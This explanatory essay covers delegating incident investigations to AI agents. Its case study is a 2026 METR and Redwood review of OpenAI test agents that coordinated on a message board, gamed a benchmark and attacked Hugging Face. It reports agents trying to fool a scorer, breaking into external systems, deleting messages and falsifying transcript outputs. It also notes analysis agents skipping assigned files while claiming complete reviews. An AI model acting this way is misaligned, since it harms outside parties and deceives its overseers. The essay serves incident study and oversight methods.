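# Using AI agents to investigate, repair and audit other AI systems after an incident

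## What it means to delegate an investigation to AI agents

After a system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised, investigators carry out a post-incident review to establish what happened, why, what to repair, and whether the repair worked. In aviation, medicine and software, people do this by reading records and talking to those involved. A group of AI agents can produce far more records than people can read, so investigators have begun to delegate the reading to other AI agents.

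An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes the next step, the program carries it out (for example, by running a command or sending a message), and the result goes back to the model, which writes another step. A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its actions, their outputs, and often the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers. Engineers measure a transcript's length in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In plain English prose, a token is about three-quarters of a word.

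In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its partner Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, which were "often many millions of tokens" long. If the average were three million tokens, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for one transcript and close to a hundred working years for all of them. In another case, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents spread over six of them, according to TechFeed, a news aggregator relaying the AI company's report.

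The METR team delegated its questions to analysis agents, which read records and report findings to an investigator. The agents whose conduct is being investigated are called subject agents. METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and often managed large numbers of sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts and gives a task. In this arrangement, called a delegation tree, a person instructs an agent, the agent instructs sub-agents, and each level summarises its results for the level above. One reason for using a tree is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and a transcript of many millions of tokens would fill several context windows.

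### From the records to the report

A review starts by preserving the records, before anyone knows which ones matter. Agents can search logs for related runs and test whether the collection is complete. Records missed at this stage stay missing, and even a careful analysis of a partial record produces confident statements about the wrong set of events. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. An analysis agent then took a random sample of messages between the subject agents and looked for the transcript each came from. Most of the messages about the attack had no matching transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity, and supplied a much fuller set. Outsiders depend on this kind of cooperation because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic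 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the companies under examination still largely control what outsiders see.

Agents can also help reconstruct the timeline. METR's transcripts did not record the times of individual actions, so analysis agents helped build a method that estimated them from moments when a subject agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. Large errors matter because claims about causes depend on the order of events. If one transcript is off by nine hours, an agent that copied a technique may appear to have invented it.

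Finding causes takes more judgement. It involves fault attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure, and then explaining why the agent took that step. An analysis agent can read the events leading up to the failure in every run and propose explanations, but a wrong explanation leads to the wrong repair. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI named training that sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and a June alert that did not stop the evaluation. METR pointed to test tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. The repairs for these three causes would be, respectively, new training rewards, alerts that halt a run, and a corrected test. The broken tasks are by far the easiest of the three to see in a transcript, because the subject agents wrote about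 them at length, while the history of a model's rewards is recorded elsewhere. An analysis agent that has only transcripts will probably favour the causes that appear in them.

Remediation means changing a system so that the cause of an incident no longer operates. Agents can write the patch, tighten permissions or draft new training data. A bad repair leaves the fault in place or adds another, and it can destroy evidence. Before the attack, agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store at OpenAI and left messages for each other there. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which OpenAI says erased the messages. It approved new runs on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were messaging each other through the new copy.

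To verify a repair before restarting a system, investigators recreate the conditions of the incident and check whether the behaviour recurs. Agents can build and run many such tests. A false pass is dangerous because it ends the review, and an agent that has misunderstood the cause may well write a repair and a test with the same flaw. Sometimes nobody outside the developer can run the test. For example, OpenAI deactivated the model behind most of the attack, and METR could not query it.

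Agents can also draft the report, and by then an early mistake looks like a fact because most readers never see the records. OpenAI's technical report drew on METR's findings, as OpenAI (2026) had said it would, and on work with the security company CrowdStrike on what the models had done inside the networks. Five weeks after METR published, its president told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Public databases also circulate accounts of the incident. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated".

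### Investigating, repairing, auditing

Using AI to check AI covers three jobs: investigation, repair and auditing. Skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another. An investigation uses a fixed record to answer a question that has a definite answer, such as whether an agent sent a message. A repair is judged by how the system behaves afterwards, and a correct account of the incident does not guarantee that the repair will work. In an audit, there is no incident to start from, and the agent probes a model for undesirable behaviour that nobody has yet seen. The agent can present the same situation to the model in many ways, but if it finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers address this with planted faults, which are defects they put into a system on purpose so that they can score the search.

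METR kept investigation separate from repair and audit. Its Hugging Face investigation excluded OpenAI's planned remediation and the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question belongs to an audit, and METR had taken it up separately in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The report places known incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly overstepped its bounds and one for what it did to avoid detection, including erasing evidence.

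### How close the examiner stands to the examined

The choice of examining model also matters. It can be the same model as the subject, with the same training but run afresh with no memory of the incident. It can also be a related model, which comes from the same developer or shares an ancestor or training data with the subject. A third option is a model from another developer, though it will be only partly unrelated because it will have learned from much of the same public text.

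METR's investigation mixed two of these. About 5 percent of the attacking agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The other roughly 95 percent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". How much training the two models share is not public.

The subject agents wrote to each other in clipped, nearly unreadable messages that other agents often seemed to understand immediately. METR suggests this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, an investigating model closely related to the subject agents may also interpret the evidence better than an unrelated one. OpenAI also made its own model more practical to use by supplying free credits and raising the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million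 tokens a minute.

METR noticed that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of whichever subject agent they were reading about, without questioning it. This could be because the agents were closely related models, or because language models generally tend to adopt the viewpoint of a long first-person account. Telling these explanations apart would require an unrelated model to examine the same transcripts. A model that had joined other agents in the attack might also shield them in its analysis, which would be worse. METR noticed no lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

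### One question, down the tree and back

In a hypothetical review of 1,200 transcripts, an investigator asks a coordinating agent, "Did any agent try to warn a human?" The coordinator turns the question into a brief, "find cases in which an agent alerted people to misconduct", and gives twelve group agents a hundred transcripts each. Each group agent starts one reader for each stretch of transcript and tells the readers to rate what they find from 1 to 5. The question has already narrowed, because "try to warn" has become "alerted", and the readers may no longer count a failed attempt.

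Three of the transcripts hold something relevant.

| In the transcript | Reader's note | Group agent's summary | Coordinator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a file named FOR_ADMIN that describes the break-in; nobody opens it | Reworded: "Wrote a notes file", rated 2 | Dropped: only ratings of 4 and 5 go up | Absent |
| An agent posts "leaked key, someone contain this" where only other agents can read it | "Raised an alarm over a leaked key", rated 5 | Reworded: "Alerted others to a leak" | Reworded: "One agent raised an alert" |
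| An agent thinks of telling the security team and decides that this is not its task | "Considered reporting, did not", rated 4 | Dropped: not an alert | Absent |

The investigator reads that one agent raised an alert and no other agent tried. Both statements are misleading, although each step that led to them was defensible on its own. A conscientious investigator might then open the transcript behind the one reported case, see that the warning went only to other agents, and conclude that no agent tried. Even after this human check, the conclusion is false because of the FOR_ADMIN file.

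Checking only the cases that agents report measures precision, the share of those cases that are real. To measure recall, the share of all real cases that the agents find, someone also has to read a sample of the cases the agents rejected.

METR asked nearly the same question in a real investigation. It ran a classifier sweep, in which a model reads every part of a set of transcripts and flags one kind of behaviour, here any attempt to alert humans or thought of doing so. The sweep returned ten hits. METR counted three to six as real, which means precision was between 30 and 60 percent, and in all of those the agent briefly considered an alert but did nothing. Recall is unknown, and a parallel sweep for tampered records missed several cases that METR found by other means. METR's analysis agents read random samples of the flagged entries as well as the top-rated ones, so they could have found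 the invented FOR_ADMIN file, but only if the sweep had flagged it. Probably hardly any agent in those transcripts tried to warn a person, but the sweep doesn't show that none did.

### Four risks, and the case for delegating anyway

The invented tree failed because each level accepted the reports from the level below without checking them, so small errors accumulated. The obvious remedy is to have another agent check the work, but this can fail when the two models share a blind spot, a kind of fault that the examining model misses because it is similar to the model it examines. Shared blind spots show up as correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Where correlated errors are common, agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right.

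Unreliable records are a separate problem, because even an agent that reads a false transcript perfectly will report false information. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the agents under investigation had made a command appear to return something other than its real output. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

People are supposed to catch these problems, but they may not be able to keep up. METR's analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages for a team of three, about snippets that made little sense out of context. The team wrote that it "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent".

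Investigators delegate to AI agents partly for speed. METR says a similar investigation without AI help would have been "completely infeasible" in the time it had, and time matters when a company restarts its experiments a day after replacing the faulty part. The AI help cost about $400,000 in credits, much less than a hundred years of salaries.

I think coverage is the better argument for delegation, and it holds up well despite the errors above. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), one or two agents were earlier believed to have carried out the attack. METR's figure of roughly 700 came from running a classifier over all the transcripts. A human team could have read a random sample instead, which works for common behaviour but not for rare behaviour. If five of 1,300 transcripts contain a warning to a human,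 a team that reads thirty at random will miss all five about 89% of the time.

METR also believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its agents made. That seems right, but finding enough time is difficult. A hundred readers might get through the transcripts in a year. They would then have to summarise what they had read for team leaders, who would summarise it again for whoever wrote the report. This is also a delegation tree, in which the readers would have better judgement than the agents but evidence could still be lost each time it was summarised.

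## Theory: how errors build up and when agreement counts as evidence

Simple formulas from probability theory describe how errors build up in a delegation tree and how much evidence a second opinion provides. These formulas apply when errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. Shared blind spots make errors dependent, and simple arithmetic shows how much this changes the results.

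### Errors in a chain

Suppose an analysis has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the conclusion is right only if every step is. If the steps fail independently, the whole chain is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this under the same assumptions. With an error rate of 1% per step, a chain of 69 steps is more likely than not to contain an error, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

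Now add a checker that catches a share c of the errors and repairs whatever it catches. An error gets through only if the step goes wrong and the checker misses it, which happens with probability e(1 − c). The chain is then right with probability (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. With invented error rates, a chain of 20 steps comes out as follows:

| Checker | Errors left per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
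|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| Catches 80% of all errors | 1% | 82% |
| Catches 80% of half the errors, none of the rest | 3% | 54% |
| Catches all of half the errors, none of the rest | 2.5% | 60% |
| Catches 80% of all errors, spoils 1% of correct steps | about 2% | 67% |

A checker that can't detect half the errors looks as good as one that can, if people test it only on errors it can detect. Extra rounds of checking don't fix this, because even catching every detectable error leaves the chain at 60%. If misses were independent between checks, three rounds at 80% would bring it to 99%. The last row of the table is also realistic. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without new information failed to improve it or made it worse.

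Errors aren't independent in practice. In one set of coding runs that Wang and colleagues cite, a model's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain some of that gap, since they cause both the first failure and the next. An experiment they describe provides better evidence. Researchers gave a model the plan and the knowledge it needed but put wrong answers in its history, and its later accuracy fell. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, and estimates from a manual reading that between 20% and 48% of agent failures on three benchmarks resemble it. An analysis agent might do the same thing by deciding early that a subject agent was only running a test, then interpreting every later message that way.

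Clustering can also make the formula overestimate how many chains fail, because errors that occur together affect fewer chains than the same number of errors spread out. In the extreme case, where a chain's steps either all fail or all succeed, a 5% error rate leaves 95% of chains perfect and makes every step wrong in the other 5%.

Errors also differ in how serious they are. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to formulas that treat all tokens alike, and cites a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended heavily on distant context. The steps in a delegation tree differ at least as much in importance. A reader that misjudges one of 1,200 transcripts changes a count by one, but a bad brief from the coordinator leads readers to answer the wrong question about all 1,200. The brief is also the easiest part of the tree for a person to check, because it is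 usually a paragraph long.

Repeating the chain can reverse this decay if someone can recognise a correct answer. If an unchecked chain is right 36% of the time, at least one of ten runs will be right about 99% of the time. This works well for a claim such as "this agent posted a password at this line", because anyone can check that line in the transcript, but not for "no agent warned a human", because no single line could confirm it.

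Repairing errors during a run also helps. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses invented rates. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive a hundred steps without repairs, compared with about 60% if agents have a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step.

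Both remedies work only if errors vary from one attempt to the next. According to *LEAD* (2026), if a model is consistently wrong on a single step, the chain fails even with majority voting, however well the model handles the other steps. Someone also has to act on the warning signs. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but no response removed the error. The sample excluded runs that recovered, so it doesn't show how often repair works.

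### What a second opinion adds

A second reviewer's agreement is evidence to the extent that they would have disagreed if the first had been wrong. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. One verdict gives odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is right. If the reviewers err independently, a second matching verdict multiplies those odds by four, to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the answer is right.

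Suppose instead that the two reviewers act as a single reviewer on 60% of questions and err independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then 0.6. When the first reviewer is right, the second agrees 92% of the time, and when the first is wrong, the second makes the same mistake 68% of the time. Agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by only 0.92/0.68, or about 1.35, which raises confidence from 80% to 84%.

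For larger groups, statisticians use an effective number of reviewers. Let v be the variance of one reviewer's errors, a measure of how much they scatter. The average of n independent reviewers has variance v/n. If every pair of reviewers has error correlation r, the variance of the average rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to v/m, the variance for m independent reviewers, gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

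Ten reviewers with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent reviewers. The number can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand such reviewers would count as fewer than 1.7. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same village tend to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models, and they counted as 2.18.

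Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this number does not predict how often a majority will be right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives an approximate accuracy from it, but only by assuming that vote totals follow a bell curve. For ten of the invented reviewers above, that approximation gives 83%, while the exact figure is 87% if all ten respond as a single reviewer on 60% of questions. Other patterns of shared error could have the same correlation but a different accuracy.

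When all ten of these reviewers agree, they are right 81% of the time, which is less often than when two of them agree. Ten independent reviewers who were each right 80% of the time would all reach the right answer only 11% of the time, so when all ten agree, the most likely explanation is that this is one of the questions on which their answers aren't independent. An investigator who sees a hundred analysis agents all agree should probably ask what they had in common.

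The hope that many reviewers will outdo one goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) presents it for voters who choose between two options and are each right with the same probability, which is above one half. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 92% with eleven. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three voters and 25% with eleven. A bigger panel of copies of a model therefore does worse than one copy on the kind of message that the model usually misreads.

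The proof needs votes to be independent so that the share of correct votes approaches p as voters are added. With a fixed correlation r between votes, the variance of that share never falls below r times the variance of one vote, so the share can still fall below one half however many people vote. *More, better or different?* (2024) recounts that Ladha proved a version of the theorem for dependent voters in 1992. The average correlation must, roughly, not grow too large, according to *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021).

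Models of dependence between voters often include an opinion leader whom the voters sometimes follow. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates such models into correlations. In a delegation tree, the coordinator's brief plays the role of opinion leader. Every reader receives it, so even readers from rival companies will share the errors it causes.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote settles any disagreement. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote the control program for a simple anti-missile system without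 discussing it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random test cases.

Every program was right on more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, including programs from different universities. For instance, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees.

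Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. If that is right, using an unrelated model removes only some of the shared errors in an investigation. For example, readers with no training in common can still misread an ambiguous transcript in the same way.

Advocates of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's paper, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. The main finding has held up in a repeat of the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that agents had written in three programming languages from the same specification. The programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many contained the same geometric mistake of computing the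 circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle around them.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a majority of three failed 131. Ron and colleagues present this as a strong case for redundancy despite correlated errors, but much of the gain seems to come from outvoting one very bad program. That program accounted for 56% of all the failures, and any two decent programs can outvote it. At the 95th percentile, where shared mistakes dominate, voting only reduced failures from 429 to 419. So a panel of analysis agents should protect well against one agent that fails badly, but poorly against a misunderstanding that most of them share.

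Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and under 30% when one model wrote all five.

Testing cannot establish that failures are independent when they are rare enough. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues this for software on which lives depend. Incident investigators have a similar problem when, for example, a set of transcripts contains only five attempts to warn a human. That is too few to measure whether two models miss the same ones, so any estimate has to come from more common behaviour or from planted cases.

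### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a classifier sweep has a recall of 60%, and the records contain five true cases (again, the numbers are invented). If the misses are independent, the sweep misses all five with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But suppose the misses have one common cause. Perhaps the readers were briefed to look for "alerts", and there is a 40% chance that the agents worded their warnings in a way the readers won't count. The sweep then misses all five cases 40% of the time and otherwise finds them all.

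Recall is 60% whether the misses are independent or share a common cause, so an investigator who knows only the recall can't tell how strongly an empty result suggests that there are no cases. Suppose the investigator starts with even odds between five cases and none. After an empty sweep, the chance of five should fall to 1% if misses are independent, but only to 29% if a common cause hides all the cases together. If there were fifty cases, independent misses would practically never hide them all, but the common cause would still do so 40% of the time.

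In real searches, different models miss some of the same things, but not all. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could rediscover software vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found. With some extra context, every model found the same 21, and no model found another 11. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, which looks like a common cause. The models' blind spots overlapped only partly on the rest, and dividing the same number of passes among different models found more vulnerabilities than giving them all to one model.

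An empty result also counts as evidence only if the agents looked at the records. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. An agent that skips a batch misses every case in it. A log of which records each agent opened would reveal this, and is much easier to check than the agent's judgement.

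If the remaining misses share a cause, running the same sweep again is nearly useless. It makes more sense to change something that might be causing them, such as the wording of the brief, the way the software splits the transcripts, or the model.

### Estimating what a search missed

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a pond. Suppose they catch and mark 40 fish, release them, and later catch another 40. If 16 of these are marked, then probably about 16/40 of all the fish in the pond are marked. Since 40 fish are marked, the pond holds about 100. In general, if two searches find A and B cases, the estimated total is A × B divided by the number of cases both searches found. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces this two-list version to Petersen in 1896.

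*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies the formula to two sets of death records and lists four conditions for using it: the sources must be independent, researchers must be able to match cases across them, every case must have the same chance of being found, and the population must not change between searches. Software engineers took up the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspections had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

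With AI agents, the main conditions to worry about are independence and equal chances. Suppose, in another invented example, that there are 100 true cases, that a model can see only half of them, and that two sweeps with that model each find 80% of the visible ones. Each sweep finds 40 cases, and if their misses among the visible cases are independent, 32 cases turn up in both. The estimated total is then 40 × 40/32 = 50. The investigators have 48 distinct cases and conclude that two are missing, when 52 are. They also believe that each sweep has a recall of 80%, when it is 40%.

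If the second sweep is replaced by a searcher that finds 40% of *all* the cases, whether or not the model can see them, that searcher also finds 40 cases, 20 visible and 20 invisible. It shares 16 with the first sweep, so the estimate is 40 × 40/16 = 100. The new searcher has the same recall as the sweep it replaces, but the estimate is now right because its misses are independent of the model's.

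Researchers in other fields know the bias well. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that lists in public health often overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found substantial underestimation and no sufficiently accurate model when there were fewer than four inspectors.

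The standard advice is to add a third list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three because researchers need an extra source to detect dependence between the others. A third list helps when sources overlap in different ways, but it won't reveal cases that every source misses, and a third closely related model will probably miss the same cases as the first two.

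Nobody observes the number of cases missing from every list, so every method relies on an assumption about how the lists depend on each other. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) calls a common version of this assumption untestable. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) takes a more modest approach and gives the range of totals that fits weaker assumptions. Investigators who have only related models could treat the estimate as a rough minimum. A high estimate would then be a warning, but the true total could still be high if the estimate were low.

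Checking a random sample of the rejected material avoids much of this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of papers that evaluate language models, took 9,815 records at random from about 133,000 that its search had left out and checked how many belonged in the survey. Scaling up from that sample, it estimated that the search had caught roughly 60% of the relevant papers and missed about 4,800. However, an AI pipeline did the checking, so relevant papers that the pipeline can't recognise are missing from this estimate too. An investigator who wants to measure a model's blind spots has to have somebody else check at least part of the sample.

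The number of kinds of defect that appear exactly once in n random encounters with defects, divided by n, is a slightly cautious estimate of the chance that the next encounter will reveal a new kind, according to *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026). If 200 randomly drawn examples of misconduct included ten kinds that appeared only once, that chance would be about 5%. The estimate doesn't cover cases that the sampling can't reach.

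### Planted cases

When true cases are rare, a random sample may contain none, so investigators can plant some. They copy some transcripts, insert examples of the behaviour, mix the copies in with the rest, and count how many of the planted cases the search reports. If it reports 18 out of 20, its recall on planted cases is 90%. Since the investigators know where every planted case is, they can also trace the level of the tree at which each missing one was lost.

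Planting only 20 cases gives an imprecise estimate of recall. A search with a true recall of 86% would still find all 20 about one time in twenty. The bigger problem is that recall on planted cases carries over to real ones only if both are equally hard to find. In the example with 100 true cases, planting only the visible kind would give a recall of 80%, double the true figure. An investigator could easily do this by accident. If the model that runs the search also writes the planted cases, it will tend to write ones that it recognises.

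Recall also depends on how many cases a file contains. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how many vulnerabilities language models found in files of C code. One model's recall fell from 0.91 with one vulnerability per file to 0.39 with nine, because the models tended to stop after finding a few. An investigator who tests a search by planting one case in each transcript would therefore overestimate its recall on transcripts in which agents misbehaved repeatedly.

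Planted cases are probably best based on real ones that came to light in some other way, such as a tip from an engineer or a chance find by a human reader. The tampered records that METR's sweep missed could be used this way. Such cases are more informative than any number of obvious examples because they show what the search misses.

### True sentences that mislead

Suppose that 10% of readers' notes describe something alarming and the other 90% are dull. Three levels of agents summarise the notes, and each level is three times as likely to keep an alarming note as a dull one. These rates are invented, but a preference that strong would not be surprising in an agent told to report what matters. The odds that a note is alarming start at 1 to 9 and triple at each level, reaching 27 to 9, or 3 to 1, at the top. As a result, 75% of what the investigator reads is alarming.

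Every sentence in that report could be true, so checking each one against its transcript would find no errors. In general, if each level favours one kind of note by a factor k, then L levels multiply its odds by k to the power L, so a preference that hardly matters in a single summary can largely determine what remains after many levels. The preference can also run the other way. If the brief asks for evidence that an agent planned an attack, notes in which the agent hesitated or refused will become rarer at the same rate.

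Summaries also drop the conditions attached to a finding. "Three readers found nothing and the fourth ran out of budget" becomes "readers found nothing", which is true of only three of the four. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified", and recommend that stored evidence keep its source, version and uncertainty each time an agent condenses it. In an investigation, each agent would send up the number of records assigned, the number read and the number of notes dropped with every summary.

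Counts alone won't show whether the dropped notes mattered. To check this, each reader could also mark a few notes at random, which the levels above would have to pass on unchanged. In the example, about 10% of the random notes would be alarming, compared with 75% of the summarised material. The investigator could see from this gap how strongly the tree had selected for alarming notes.

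## Case report: the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood ran into several of these problems when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, and they published enough about their methods to show where each one arose.

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but from 8 July about 1,200 of them used an internal software store as a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within four hours, according to METR, the agents had found a way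 to work out the flag for any task. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it, although OpenAI ran no such check. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where most hoped to find clues about the scorer. They reached its production systems and some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

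### How the team worked

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI originally agreed to one two-day visit, but invited them back twice because their drafts listed gaps in the records they had been able to read.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million on the last day | Little with confidence |
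| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | All 1.2 million entries | How the agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | All 1.2 million entries | Who wrote what, which projects the agents pursued, and that some records were false |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which the agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit the board's length limit. Analysis agents helped sort the fragments into about 6,000 files and separate out about 63,000 ordinary messages. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

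OpenAI's anti-hacking filters on GPT-5.6 Sol initially interfered with the team's analysis of the attack. OpenAI then let the team use the model without them, which METR calls crucial.

The main tool was the classifier sweep. For each sweep, the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol one context window of transcript at a time and asked it to list the entries that best showed a particular kind of behaviour. The model explained each entry, put it in a subcategory, and rated its importance from 1 to 5 using a rubric the team had developed with AI help. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample that included every subcategory. It went back to some of the transcripts, sometimes told a sub-agent to read one in full, and wrote a document on how common the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy examples. The investigators read many of these documents, a large number of messages, and stretches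 of transcript that an analysis agent had usually picked.

The team ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts. In some, they looked for specific acts, such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages, tampering with transcripts or trying to alert a human. In others, they looked for looser categories such as "large joint projects" and "team structures".

Delegating to agents moved the bottleneck from reading the transcripts to reading the agents' analysis of them. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, the agents could read all 1,300 once in about ten minutes at the highest rate limit that OpenAI allowed. At 500 words a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read a thousand pages of the analysis once. The team didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis of joint projects or team structures. For a third sweep, on evading security checks, it used examples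 from an earlier version instead, which covered fewer transcripts.

The team used a longer process to sort messages by project. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages that each subject agent had written or read, and summarised them using the surrounding context. An analysis agent devised 56 categories of work, and GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, assigned each message to one. The resulting database held about 110,000 messages, which METR thinks is an overcount, largely because it included messages that agents tried and failed to post. The team built this process at the last minute and never inspected what context Terra had received. It did notice that Terra was bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with transcripts, so it merged the two categories in its graphs.

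The $400,000 in free credits, about $300 per transcript, paid for many passes over every transcript, but each one received very little human attention.

### Errors from missing records

The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so they show a lot about the attack and less about what else the agents were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for the name of the message board, which brought in agents that had used the board for any purpose. Of these, 1,074 ran on the internal research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model doing the analysis, had written about a tenth of the new transcripts, although it accounted for only about 5% of the attacking agents.

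Until the team saw the fuller set on its third visit, it thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a phase of some shared project. In fact, it was usually the name of an agent. An agent called PHASEONE10841 had started the message board and later handed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. METR calls the second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest of its name. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

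Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team did not discover the role of PHASEONE[big], the falsified records and the broad structure of the agents' projects until the third visit. The team did not have a decent understanding of many of these until the last day.

The report could easily have come out without any of this. On 3 August, the team told OpenAI that it would be happy to proceed with the records it had, as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything the team had asked for would have taken much longer. A test that the team ran on its second visit changed the outcome.

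### Tracing messages to their authors

This test matched a random sample of messages to the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Of the 100 messages in the first sample, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent matched only three of those. OpenAI then searched for the same 15 more carefully and matched six. In its larger sample of 2,000 messages, about 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI matched 25% of those. Its estimate of roughly 30% allows for some missed matches.

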